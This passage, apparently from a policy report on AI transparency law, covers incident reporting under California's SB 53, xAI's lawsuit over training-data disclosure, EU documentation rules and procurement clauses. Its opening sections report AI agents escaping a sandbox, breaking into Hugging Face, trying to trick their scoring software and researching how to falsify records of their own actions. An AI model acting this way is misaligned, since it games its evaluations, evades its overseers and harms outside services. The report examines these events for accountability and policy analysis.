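The first three categories of critical safety incident did not apply, because the break-in injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars of damage. It is less clear whether the fourth applied. The text of the law excludes only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI's test measured hacking ability, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law excludes this kind of evaluation.

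In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The METR and Redwood report later found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and had succeeded at some points in about 7% of the transcripts examined. This evidence strengthens the case that the agents used deception, though they were mainly trying to fool the software they believed would score their work. The Cal OES official gave the office's view 16 days before the evidence became public.

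It is uncertain whether the event demonstrated a "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI called the event a "warning shot" and wrote that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. But Arnold and Llerena consider this requirement the hardest part of the definition to satisfy, because the harm was limited. They also see a basic flaw in the rule, since a developer may have to investigate an incident thoroughly to learn whether it must report it, when the report is meant to prompt that investigation. They suggest requiring a brief notice first and details later.

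The EU Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the event better, because it does not require an injury. However, the model that drove most of the attack was an internal prototype, so the Code may not have covered it. KQED reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but the reported statement does not identify them.

California's first annual incident report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will contain only anonymised, combined information about incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so it may not mention the year's best-known case. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI disclosed an escape, that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar ones soon afterwards, and that OpenAI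 now favours a stronger law.

### What the published accounts left out

OpenAI's first account was prompt but incomplete. On 21 July, OpenAI described one of the models as "pre-release", which suggested a forthcoming product, but a week later it explained that the model was a research prototype never intended for release. In the first account, OpenAI also omitted the warning signs from May and June, and said that the agents had broken in to get test answers.

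Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, corrected that last point. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's technical report still describes an attempt to find or steal solutions, though the company's blog post is closer to the investigators' account.

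The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They relied heavily on AI tools to read this material and warn that the tools were often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits, of which the team used roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

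The more serious limit was the scope. OpenAI restricted the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and the terms excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. The investigators' report is strong evidence of how the agents behaved, but it does not assess how OpenAI's managers responded to the warnings. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they did not verify its account of those warnings.

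In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. Without them, outsiders cannot judge how far the wording encouraged the behaviour. Forlini also found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's, which included code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI did not name one of the other organisations whose service the agents used, calling it only "Organization 1".

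OpenAI has also not explained why the team that noticed the problem in May did not get the evaluations stopped. It says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signs. The European Commission's questions to the company and the lawsuit California filed in November may reveal more. Mission Local reports that Reuters has since linked OpenAI to another incident in May that the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website.

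## Deciding what to withhold, and defending it

In its account of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI left out the instructions it had given its agents and called one organisation "Organization 1". There can be good reasons for such omissions, since instructions might help someone repeat an attack and an organisation might not want to be named. A developer that withholds something should be able to name the harm that publishing it would cause and explain why withholding less would not prevent that harm.

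### Four reasons for withholding

Under California law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner has tried to keep it secret. The relevant harm is that disclosure would let a competitor do something it cannot do now. A competitor would gain nothing from learning that a developer used Common Crawl, which is free and widely used. It could gain a lot from a list of obscure websites that improved a model's legal reasoning, or from the proportions in which the developer mixed its data. The developer could instead describe the websites as "English-language court filings from 2015 to 2025". That would tell a law firm roughly what the model had learned from, but a website's owner would still not know that the developer had used the site.

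Security is a good reason to withhold a working method of getting past a safeguard, or the answers to a test on dangerous viruses, but a poor reason to withhold the test score. Secrecy can also hide a missing safeguard. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain training data is probably the best protection against misuse of AI for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done it. A list of the removed papers would show attackers what to read, so the developer could instead publish the subjects it filtered, the number of documents it removed and how it checked the filter.

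A developer has reason to withhold a dataset that contains personal data, but can usually still describe it. For example, the maker of a medical transcription app can disclose that it trained on 40,000 consultations from two hospitals without exposing any patient. It should describe small groups in broader categories, because a phrase like "three patients with a rare disease at a hospital in Fresno" might identify someone.

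Withholding information for fear of copyright suits is harder to defend. A developer may believe it used copyrighted works lawfully and still dread publishing a list of them, because defending hundreds of suits is expensive even for a company that wins them all. But secrecy protects a company that broke the law equally well, and it keeps people who may have a claim from finding out.

Withholding the names of training works may only postpone disclosure, because a court can order a developer to identify them once a copyright owner sues. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a case in which Meta had named only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material. The judge said the idea that Meta had used no others "seems rather fanciful to me". Courts can limit the commercial damage with protective orders, which let the other side examine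 material without making it public. A court issued one for training data in Tremblay v. OpenAI, a suit by authors.

### Redacting a report under SB 53

California's SB 53 lets a frontier developer redact its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Avoiding lawsuits is not a permitted reason. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without causing the harm it is trying to prevent. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

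Suppose an imaginary developer has written this paragraph for its transparency report:

> We asked the model 120 questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses. It answered 71% correctly, compared with an average of 58% for the virologists we hired. Testers got past our biology filter in 9 of 200 attempts by disguising requests as crossword clues. We have fixed 7 of the 9 cases.

An acceptable redaction would remove only the method:

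> We asked the model 120 questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses. It answered 71% correctly, compared with an average of 58% for the virologists we hired. Testers got past our biology filter in 9 of 200 attempts by [five words removed for public safety because they describe a method that still sometimes works]. We have fixed 7 of the 9 cases.

This one would be unacceptable:

> We asked the model questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses. [Redacted for safety and commercial reasons.] Our safeguards performed well.

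The second version removes scores that would not help an attacker, and gives two reasons for withholding information without saying which applies to each omission. Its last sentence would mislead readers, who would not guess that the filter had failed in 4.5% of attempts or that two of the failures remained. That sentence could also break SB 53's rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The acceptable version tells attackers that a weakness exists, but most would assume that anyway.

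SB 53 does not require the developer to file the full text with the state. The five-year rule preserves that text as evidence, but someone has to ask for it, and the description of the redaction may be their only reason to ask.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

AB 2013, California's law on training data, has no redaction rule. That omission gives xAI one of its best arguments in xAI v. Bonta, the first major court case about an AI transparency law. xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, is Elon Musk's AI company and makes the Grok models. Rob Bonta is California's attorney general.

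xAI filed its 55-page complaint on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, it called AB 2013 an "unconstitutional trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company made three claims:

- The law takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids.
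- The law compels it to speak, which violates the First Amendment.
- The law is so vague that a company cannot know how to comply.

*Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) developed these claims and asked the court to block enforcement while the case continued. Its property argument relied on Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto, a 1984 case in which the Supreme Court recognised that trade secrets can be property. A secret that a company must publish loses all its value as a secret, whereas a landowner who must obey a planning rule still has the land.

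The lawyers' example concerned legal data. Many developers collect court decisions from the courts' websites, but one might find a less obvious source that makes its model better. If the law forces that developer to name the source, its competitors can collect the same data without having to search for it. Consumers cannot tell from the source's name whether the model is any good, and would learn more from test results. xAI began building models in early 2023, before legislators introduced the bill, yet the law covers releases since January 2022. The law also gives companies no way to mark anything as confidential, though California included such a protection in SB 53 a year later.

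This is a serious argument against forcing a company to name every source. It is weaker against the "high-level summary" that AB 2013 requires. xAI also did not show that it had a source like the one in the example, and test results cannot show whether a developer had licences or used personal information.

The vagueness claim has some merit too. The statute does not define "dataset" or "data point", and it does not specify how long the summary must be. xAI's lawyers wrote that the company could not know whether to produce 100 words or 100 pages.

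xAI nonetheless published a summary on 30 December, the day after it sued, and told the court that the document revealed no trade secrets. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that it names broad groups of sources, including public internet data and third-party material. The motion cites it as the "xAI Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", a title that would not lead an illustrator to expect information about training data.

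If that summary is enough, the law has not made xAI reveal any secrets, but xAI fears that California will demand more. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general summaries, and that xAI's property claim would be much weaker if the attorney general accepted them. As of January 2026, the attorney general had not issued any guidance. The state could settle much of the argument by publishing an example of a summary it considers sufficient.

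### How courts test compelled disclosures

In the United States, the right to free speech includes a right not to speak, which covers facts as well as opinions. Courts still uphold many disclosure laws, such as those requiring ingredient lists on food. Whether a court upholds a disclosure law depends largely on which of three tests it applies.

| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
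|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that compel or restrict speech because of its content, outside commercial speech | A compelling interest, and a rule closely fitted to it |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from Central Hudson (1980) | Restrictions on commercial speech, and compelled commercial statements that do not qualify for the Zauderer test | A substantial interest, which the rule directly advances without being more extensive than necessary |
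| Zauderer (1985) | Compelled commercial statements that are purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, without an unjustified or undue burden |

The first dispute is therefore whether a training-data summary is commercial speech. The core of commercial speech is speech that proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, also counts some factual information about products as commercial speech. In Stolfi, it upheld an Oregon law in 2025 that requires drug manufacturers to report information to a state agency.

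The same court had ruled against California in 2024 in X Corp. v. Bonta, a case about a law that made social media companies report how they moderated several controversial kinds of content. The judges held that a company's existing policies might be commercial speech, but that its opinions about those policies and its reasons for them were not.

Most of AB 2013 is on the safer side of that line because it requires developers to disclose facts, such as collection dates and licences. The riskiest parts require a developer to explain how its datasets serve the system's purpose and why it cleaned them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting California, argues that there is no controversy about why developers clean data. That is true of removing duplicates, but less so of removing hate speech or political propaganda. A law that requires developers to give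 fuller reasons for their choices of data may be harder to defend than one that requires names and dates.

### The ruling of 4 March 2026

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He agreed that xAI could sue, because it had disclosed only a little and the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it. But he found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win any of its claims. PPC Land (2026) summarises his reasoning on each.

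Judge Bernal accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets. But xAI had written mostly about AI companies in general, and did not allege that its datasets were unique, that they were much larger or smaller than its competitors', or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of its "generalizations and hypotheticals". A developer that expects to defend a secret should record exactly which fact is secret, who knows it, how the company protects it and what a competitor could do with it. It can ask the court to keep those details confidential.

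The speech claim came closest to succeeding. Judge Bernal distinguished laws that make companies report to the government from laws, like AB 2013, that make them address the public directly. Laws that compel public statements generally face strict scrutiny unless they concern commercial speech. He concluded that AB 2013 probably does, because it helps people choose between AI products, and applied intermediate scrutiny. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use information about training data. He was less sure whether the law demanded more than it needed to, because the parties had produced little evidence about that. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win this claim, according to excerpts published by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

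xAI had also argued that the law aimed to influence what models say by exposing "biased" data. Judge Bernal replied that this language came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and that neither the statute nor any legislator had used it.

On vagueness, the judge noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty. He also held that a list of topics can give fair warning even if it isn't exhaustive. He did not decide whether a developer must describe the data behind a third party's model that it has licensed or built into its own system, because xAI had not alleged that it had such a system. The question therefore remains open for firms that tune other companies' models.

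### The appeal

xAI appealed on 17 March, and Judge Bernal later paused the case in his own court. In its brief of July 2026, quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), California argued that the law requires facts that help consumers compare AI products: "That is classic commercial speech".

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed a friend-of-court brief for California, joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups. They asked the court to go further than Judge Bernal and apply the Zauderer test. xAI says the test covers only misleading advertising, but the group cites a 2019 case in which the Ninth Circuit rejected that limit. xAI also objects that it has no economic motive to publish the summary. The group replies that tobacco companies have no economic motive to publish health warnings either, and courts have upheld those.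 The Knight Institute, a free-speech institute at Columbia University, filed a second brief for California, arguing that accurate information about products serves the First Amendment's purpose and that xAI has not shown an undue burden (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

The main support for xAI's position comes from a separate challenge to the Stolfi decision, on which Judge Bernal relied. The drug industry's trade association has asked the US Supreme Court to review that decision. The association argues that the Ninth Circuit chose the wrong speech test, and that a company should not lose its claim to compensation for lost secrets because it works in a heavily regulated industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pharma Group Tells Justices Oregon Law Threatens Trade Secrets* (2026). xAI (2026) filed a friend-of-court brief in that case, warning against new categories of speech with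 less constitutional protection. On 22 June the Supreme Court asked the federal government for its views. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, explains that the justices make this request for only about a dozen of the thousands of petitions they receive each term, and that it suggests they are considering taking the case.

At the Ninth Circuit's hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Popular AI reports that the court had published no decision by 28 November. The judges are deciding only whether to block the law temporarily, and developers must comply with it in the meantime.

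The judges' reasoning in xAI's lawsuit could matter more than the result. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers worry a ruling that applies strict scrutiny would also endanger SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis for suing. A win for xAI on trade secrets would probably threaten SB 53 less, because that law lets developers redact trade secrets. Redaction wouldn't resolve the speech claim, since a company could still object to publishing the rest.

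### Disclosing part of the information

A developer or legislator can often choose an option between full publication and silence. These options are sometimes called tiered disclosure, and each leaves some readers worse off.

| Method | What it protects | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a regulator but not the public | Trade secrets, unfixed weaknesses | Customers and researchers cannot use the information or notice errors in it |
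| Give ranges instead of figures | Exact amounts and proportions | Small changes and inconsistencies between documents |
| Publish later | Weaknesses that the developer can fix, and secrets that lose value with time | Information when they must decide whether to buy or sue |
| Let researchers in under supervision | Personal data and the dataset itself | The ability to choose their own questions and repeat the work |

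Reporting to a regulator is the easiest of these to defend in court, given Judge Bernal's distinction. SB 53's summaries of internal use work this way, and the EU's Model Documentation Form separates facts for regulators from facts for downstream developers. The public then depends on officials who may lack the time or expertise to read the reports. Under Oregon's drug law, the agency normally keeps trade secrets confidential but can publish one if it finds that the public interest requires it. The drug industry objects to that power, although the agency must decide about each secret individually, which AB 2013 does not require.

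Ranges work well if they are narrow. AB 2013 allows them, so a developer that trained on 400 billion tokens could report "300 to 500 billion". The EU's middle band for text, from 1 billion to 10 trillion, conceals far more than is needed to protect most trade secrets.

A developer that delays publication should set the date in advance, because otherwise it may never publish. Security researchers often give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. The same approach would suit the crossword trick in the imaginary report. It is less suitable for information about training data, because customers choose models soon after release and American authors generally have three years to bring a copyright claim.

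Under supervised access, a researcher could search a dataset on the developer's computers for patients' names, then publish the number found without copying any records. The developer usually controls who gets access and what they may examine. OpenAI, for example, limited the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in to 18 days of events.

The developer with the unusual legal source could combine several of these methods by naming the source to a regulator, describing it publicly as "a collection of court filings, 2 to 4 billion tokens", and committing to publish the name after a year. A law firm would immediately learn most of what it needs, while competitors would not learn the name until the year was up. This would be risky under AB 2013, however, because the law requires a summary of the "sources or owners" of datasets and has no exception for trade secrets.

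## Informing the companies and governments that buy or build on a model

A firm that builds hospital software on someone else's model is responsible for a component it cannot inspect. Under the EU's AI Act, the seller of a high-risk system must document the system's accuracy, limits and data. If the firm uses the model through an API, the developer holds many of the facts the firm needs for that documentation.

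The AI Act therefore entitles downstream developers to some information that the public does not get. California's AB 2013 and the three state frontier laws have no equivalent. They require disclosure to the public or the state, so an American business customer that wants more has to negotiate for it.

### One form for three readers

The EU Code's Model Documentation Form brings together the information that Article 53 requires, as Oliver and Bommasani explain in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*. A signatory can use its own format if it records the same information. The table shows which information each party receives.

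| Subject | Downstream developers | National authorities | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, versions, release dates, any earlier model it started from | Same, plus evidence of authenticity | Same as national authorities |
| Size | A range, such as 50 to 100 billion parameters | Same range | Number of parameters, to two significant figures |
| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended uses, suitable or unsuitable kinds of system | Same | Same |
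| Integration | Hardware, software and other technical means required | Nothing | Nothing |
| Data | Types, broad categories of source, cleaning methods | Also how the developer obtained the data, its languages and subjects, checks for bias, and approximate amount | Same, with a more precise amount |
| Training | Nothing beyond a general description of the architecture | Main steps, reasons for design choices, computing to the nearest power of ten | Same, with computing to two significant figures |
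| Energy | Nothing | Energy used in training | Same |

To apply the AI Act's one-third limit, a firm that tunes a model needs to know how much computing the original took, but the form does not give downstream developers that figure. The form also has no row for test scores or known errors, so even the AI Office cannot use it to judge how well the model works.

Developers must complete the documentation by the time they place the model on the EU market. They should then provide the information in the downstream column without waiting for a request, and publish contact details for anyone who needs more. A downstream developer can request additional information that it needs to understand the model's relevant abilities and limits, or to comply with the AI Act. The model's developer has 14 days to answer, except in exceptional circumstances, and can still protect its trade secrets. If it ignores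 the request, the downstream developer can complain to the AI Office.

The AI Office and national authorities see the columns meant for them only on request. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office, which sets the deadline. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and cover only what the authority strictly needs. Developers must update the documentation when the facts change and keep old versions until ten years after the model's release. A hospital investigating an old error could therefore still benefit from the version that was current at the time, if its software supplier can get it.

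### When the product is high-risk

Article 25 of the AI Act also requires a company that sells a high-risk system, such as software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, to have a written agreement with each firm that supplies a component, tool or service for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the seller needs to comply with the Act.

Makers of free, open-source components are exempt from the agreement requirement, but makers of general-purpose models are not, even if their models are open. The developer of an open model may therefore need an agreement with a firm that sells a high-risk system, even when Article 53 does not require the developer to give most downstream firms documentation. The Act does not specify how a firm that only downloaded the weights should obtain this agreement.

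Article 25 also covers a company that turns someone else's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose. That company takes over the legal responsibility. The original maker must give it the necessary documentation and help, unless the maker clearly ruled out high-risk use beforehand.

These rules leave a lot to negotiation. Article 25 sets no deadline for answering questions, protects trade secrets, and does not oblige a developer to accept a customer it doesn't want. A small software firm may have to accept a large developer's standard terms or use a different model. The Act allows the AI Office to recommend model contract terms, which small firms could cite when negotiating.

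The Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. A firm that signs a long contract before then should still ask for the agreement, because it will have less leverage once its product depends on the model.

### A worked example: emergency triage on a rented model

Suppose a Polish firm sells software that reads a nurse's notes and suggests how urgently a doctor should see each patient. The software runs on a model that the firm rents through an API and has not tuned. The model's developer has signed the Code, and the firm can find answers to some of its questions in the developer's *Model Documentation Form*.

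| What the firm needs to know | Does the form tell it? |
|---|---|
| Does the developer allow emergency triage? | Yes, in the acceptable use policy, if the policy is specific enough |
| Which version is the firm renting, and did it start from another company's model? | Yes |
| How long can the notes be? | Yes, if the model has a defined limit |
| Where did the training data come from? | Only in categories, such as web crawling or user data |
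| Did the data include Polish? | No, but the public training-data summary should list the languages |
| Did the developer check the data for bias? | No, only authorities see this |
| How often does the model misread medical notes? | No |
| How much warning will the firm get before the model changes? | No |
| Does the developer keep patients' notes? | No, the firm needs a data-protection contract |

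The firm should read the acceptable use policy first, because if it forbids medical triage, the other answers no longer matter. It can then use the 14-day procedure for the gaps. A request for "all information about the training data" would be easy to refuse. This one would be harder:

> We are building emergency triage software for Polish hospitals. Which of your tests covered medical text in Polish, and what were the scores? Did you check whether results differed by patients' sex or age? We need this to document our system's accuracy and limits under the AI Act.

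The developer may reply that it never tested the model on Polish medical text. That is still useful, because the firm then knows that all the evidence must come from its own tests. It would need those tests anyway, because a high score on medical exam questions would not show how well the finished product handles abbreviations and typing errors in a busy emergency department.

The hospital has no right to the form, because the form's downstream column is for companies that build AI systems with the model, and the hospital is buying a finished system. The firm should therefore make sure its contract with the developer lets it pass on the facts the hospital needs.

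### The model underneath Composer 2

Cursor sells a code editor with built-in AI models. In March 2026 it launched Composer 2 without mentioning that the model was built from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Customers learned this only because someone intercepted the traffic from Cursor's software. The form's row for earlier models covers this information.

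VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* describes how a developer known as Fynn discovered this within hours by routing the editor's requests through a local server and finding a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor had blocked this kind of interception with its previous model and soon blocked it again. A Cursor executive, Lee Robinson, confirmed the connection the same day, and co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that leaving it out of the announcement was a mistake.

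Moonshot's public licence allows commercial use but, unusually, requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently in its interface. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, traces this condition to the release of Kimi K2 in July 2025. Cursor announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, or about $83 million a month, about four times the revenue threshold.

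It is uncertain whether Cursor broke that condition. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement in which Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an "authorized commercial partnership". The statement does not show whether the partnership had its own terms on naming the model.

EU law probably required Cursor to name the model anyway. According to Robinson, about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Cursor therefore used about three times as much computing as went into the base, which is nine times the AI Act's limit for modifiers. If Composer 2 was on the EU market and counted as a general-purpose model, Cursor had to publish a training-data summary naming the base model when it released Composer 2, although the European Commission could not yet enforce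 this. California's AB 2013 would have helped less, because it covers datasets and does not require developers to name a base model.

Most of Cursor's customers would not have received the Model Documentation Form, because a programmer using a code editor is not building an AI system with the model. Cursor is also not on the European Commission's list of signatories.

Some customers had reason to want the base model's name because they have rules against Chinese components, and others might have wanted to check its licence or known faults. But customers could not have learned from the name alone where their code was going. Fireworks hosted the model, so using Composer 2 did not necessarily mean sending code to Moonshot. A useful disclosure would have named both companies and explained what each did.

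Cursor has since become more open about the base model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 and describes how Cursor trained it further on a large dataset, mostly code. Cursor discloses on its product page that the next version, Composer 2.5, uses the same base. But *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* still lists Cursor's added data as undisclosed.

### What US agencies must request

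Large buyers can insist on disclosure before they sign, and the US government has made this a general policy for large language models. Memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), sets out the policy. Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget, sent it to federal agencies on 11 December 2025. The memo carries out President Trump's executive order on "woke AI", which tells agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral.

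Agencies must ask every seller of a language model for four things:

- the acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the two principles

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic already publish most of this, so the minimum adds little to what an agency could find itself. An agency can ask for more if its planned use justifies it. The memo's longer list includes the model's standing instructions, its content filters, and the methods and results of tests for bias. It also includes any training done outside the United States, changes made to comply with foreign regulations, and controls added by a seller that did not develop the model. An agency considering Composer 2 could have uncovered Moonshot's role by asking about foreign training, although the list does not explicitly include the name of a base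 model.

The memo's political purpose limits its value as a transparency rule. It says an agency's additional requests should be directly relevant to truthfulness or neutrality, which gives the agency little support for asking about copyright licences or annotators' pay. Even on neutrality, the memo's list does not specifically include where the training data came from. An article in Lawfare argues that buyers need this information because politically polarised sources produce polarised answers. Its author is not neutral, since their organisation joined a coalition that warned the budget office against buying xAI's Grok.

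Agencies often buy models through resellers, and the memo acknowledges that what they can learn then depends on the developer's willingness to help. It also says agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. But it tells them to make the disclosure requirements material to payment, which helps them end a contract if a seller refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

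### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies use, has written a more detailed clause. Its first draft, in March 2026, was much broader. That draft would have required contractors to disclose every AI system they used in performing the contract and to use only American ones, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026).

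The June draft dropped the outright ban on foreign AI and introduced four flow-down clauses, which are contract terms that a company must pass on to its own suppliers. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, explain that these covered companies that develop models, run them, adapt them, or deliver the finished service. A company with several roles would have had to accept several clauses. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called the duty unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who may have no contract with the companies that download their models, or even know of them.

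GSA issued the final text in late September. The duty to pass on the clause now depends on whether a supplier handles government data (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the main duties are that the contractor must use its best efforts to vet these suppliers, report a material violation within 72 hours, and show compliance through contract terms, signed statements from suppliers and records of its checks.

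The new test suits the clause's main purpose of protecting government data, but it is a poor way to learn where a model came from. A cloud company that processes an agency's documents must accept the clause. A developer whose weights the contractor downloaded and runs on its own computers never handles those documents, so it appears to fall outside the definition of a subcontractor. Contractors need not pass on the clause's restrictions on foreign control for models whose code, weights and data are all public, but this exception does not cover models with only their weights public. A contractor using one of these may therefore need facts about foreign control from a developer that has no duty to supply them.

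The rules on model changes are stronger. Contractors have seven days to tell the government about a material change that significantly increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less accurate. This wording could cover a change to the model's instructions as well as to its weights. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the clause also gives agencies access to a replacement model and lets them run their own tests. Zava recommends that private buyers copy this structure, but recognises that they lack GSA's bargaining power. For example, a clinic that depends on a model could ask for 60 days of access to both the old and new versions and compare them on the same past cases.

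The clause still reflects the executive order. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that contractors must provide documents and test methods related to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although GSA removed the list of principles. The government can also test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. A contractor deciding which tests to document would have the same problem.

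The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", which lets GSA use it before completing a formal rule. Contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts. GSA has promised a formal rulemaking with public comment, which will probably change the wording, but has not given dates.

### Model clauses for public buyers in the EU

Public bodies in the EU can use ready-made contract terms to buy AI. In March 2025, a network of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published updated model clauses, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other AI. For example, a city buying software to assess benefit claims would attach the full version to its ordinary contract.

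The full version turns many of the AI Act's requirements into promises to the buyer. The supplier must provide technical documentation and instructions, keep records of how the system operates, help the buyer explain its results, and allow audits. The main contract still covers payment, liability and intellectual property. The clauses are voluntary, but a public body that uses them can obtain these commitments now instead of waiting for the postponed high-risk rules. The clauses bind only the company that signs them, so a supplier that rents its model still needs matching terms from the model's developer.

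### Source facts in American health software

The US health department has required disclosure through its certification of electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for software companies, but most seek it because hospitals that do not use certified software can lose part of their Medicare payments.

A rule finalised in December 2023 added requirements for predictive tools, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. From January 2025, certified software that came with such a tool had to let users see 31 facts about it, called source attributes. These included the tool's purpose, uses to avoid, training data, checks for fairness, performance in outside tests and schedule for updates. If a hospital added another company's tool itself, the software had to include a place to record these facts, but the software company did not have to find them.

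In December 2025 the department's health-technology office proposed dropping these requirements, often called the "model card" rules, as part of a plan to remove more than half of its certification criteria. The public could comment until 27 February 2026. Software companies should check the current criteria before removing the model card information from their products.

Certification tested whether software could display the facts, so it doesn't show that doctors read them. A doctor with a deteriorating patient is unlikely to open a page about training data, but the information could still be useful to the people who choose the tool and decide which wards should have it, since they have the time and expertise to use it. They could ask for the 31 facts before purchase, whatever certification requires, and give doctors a short warning such as "not tested on children" next to the tool's prediction.

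## Holding suppliers to the same standard

A developer may have to tell a hospital or a regulator where its training data came from, but the firm that sold it the data often has no legal duty to tell the developer. The AI Act has rules covering base models and components of high-risk systems, but otherwise the developer mostly has to obtain this information by contract.

The procedure is to list the suppliers, rank them by risk, question them, write the contract, check what they deliver and act when one fails. Several large developers publish their terms for suppliers, so outsiders can see what a powerful buyer demands, but not how often it checks that suppliers comply.

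### Listing and ranking the suppliers

Payment records are a good place to start identifying suppliers, but they miss everything that engineers download for free, such as public datasets, open-weight models and open-source software. For each supplier, the developer should record what it provides, which models depend on it and which subcontractors it uses. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures*, which are part of its supplier contracts, require suppliers to name every critical sub-supplier and its country of origin on request. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) treats the use of subcontractors as "a high-risk factor" and requires suppliers to disclose any that will handle personal or confidential data.

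Price is a poor measure of a supplier's risk. A cheap collection of text can be a developer's riskiest purchase because the text is hard to remove from a finished model, whereas a company can replace expensive accounting software within months. An annotation firm is also high-risk if it sees unreleased models or holds its workers' identity documents.

Microsoft ranks suppliers partly by a profile in which they declare what data they handle, where they handle it and whether they use subcontractors. A supplier that processes ordinary personal data on its own premises may only have to declare that it complies with Microsoft's rules. If it uses subcontractors, it must also pay for an independent assessment or submit certificates, so it can save money by not declaring the subcontractors. Microsoft's purchasing software blocks orders that do not match a supplier's approved profile, but it cannot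 block undeclared subcontractors.

### Questions to ask before signing

The developer can take most of its questions for suppliers from its own disclosure duties. For example, if it must tell Californians whether its data includes personal information, it has to ask the seller of that data.

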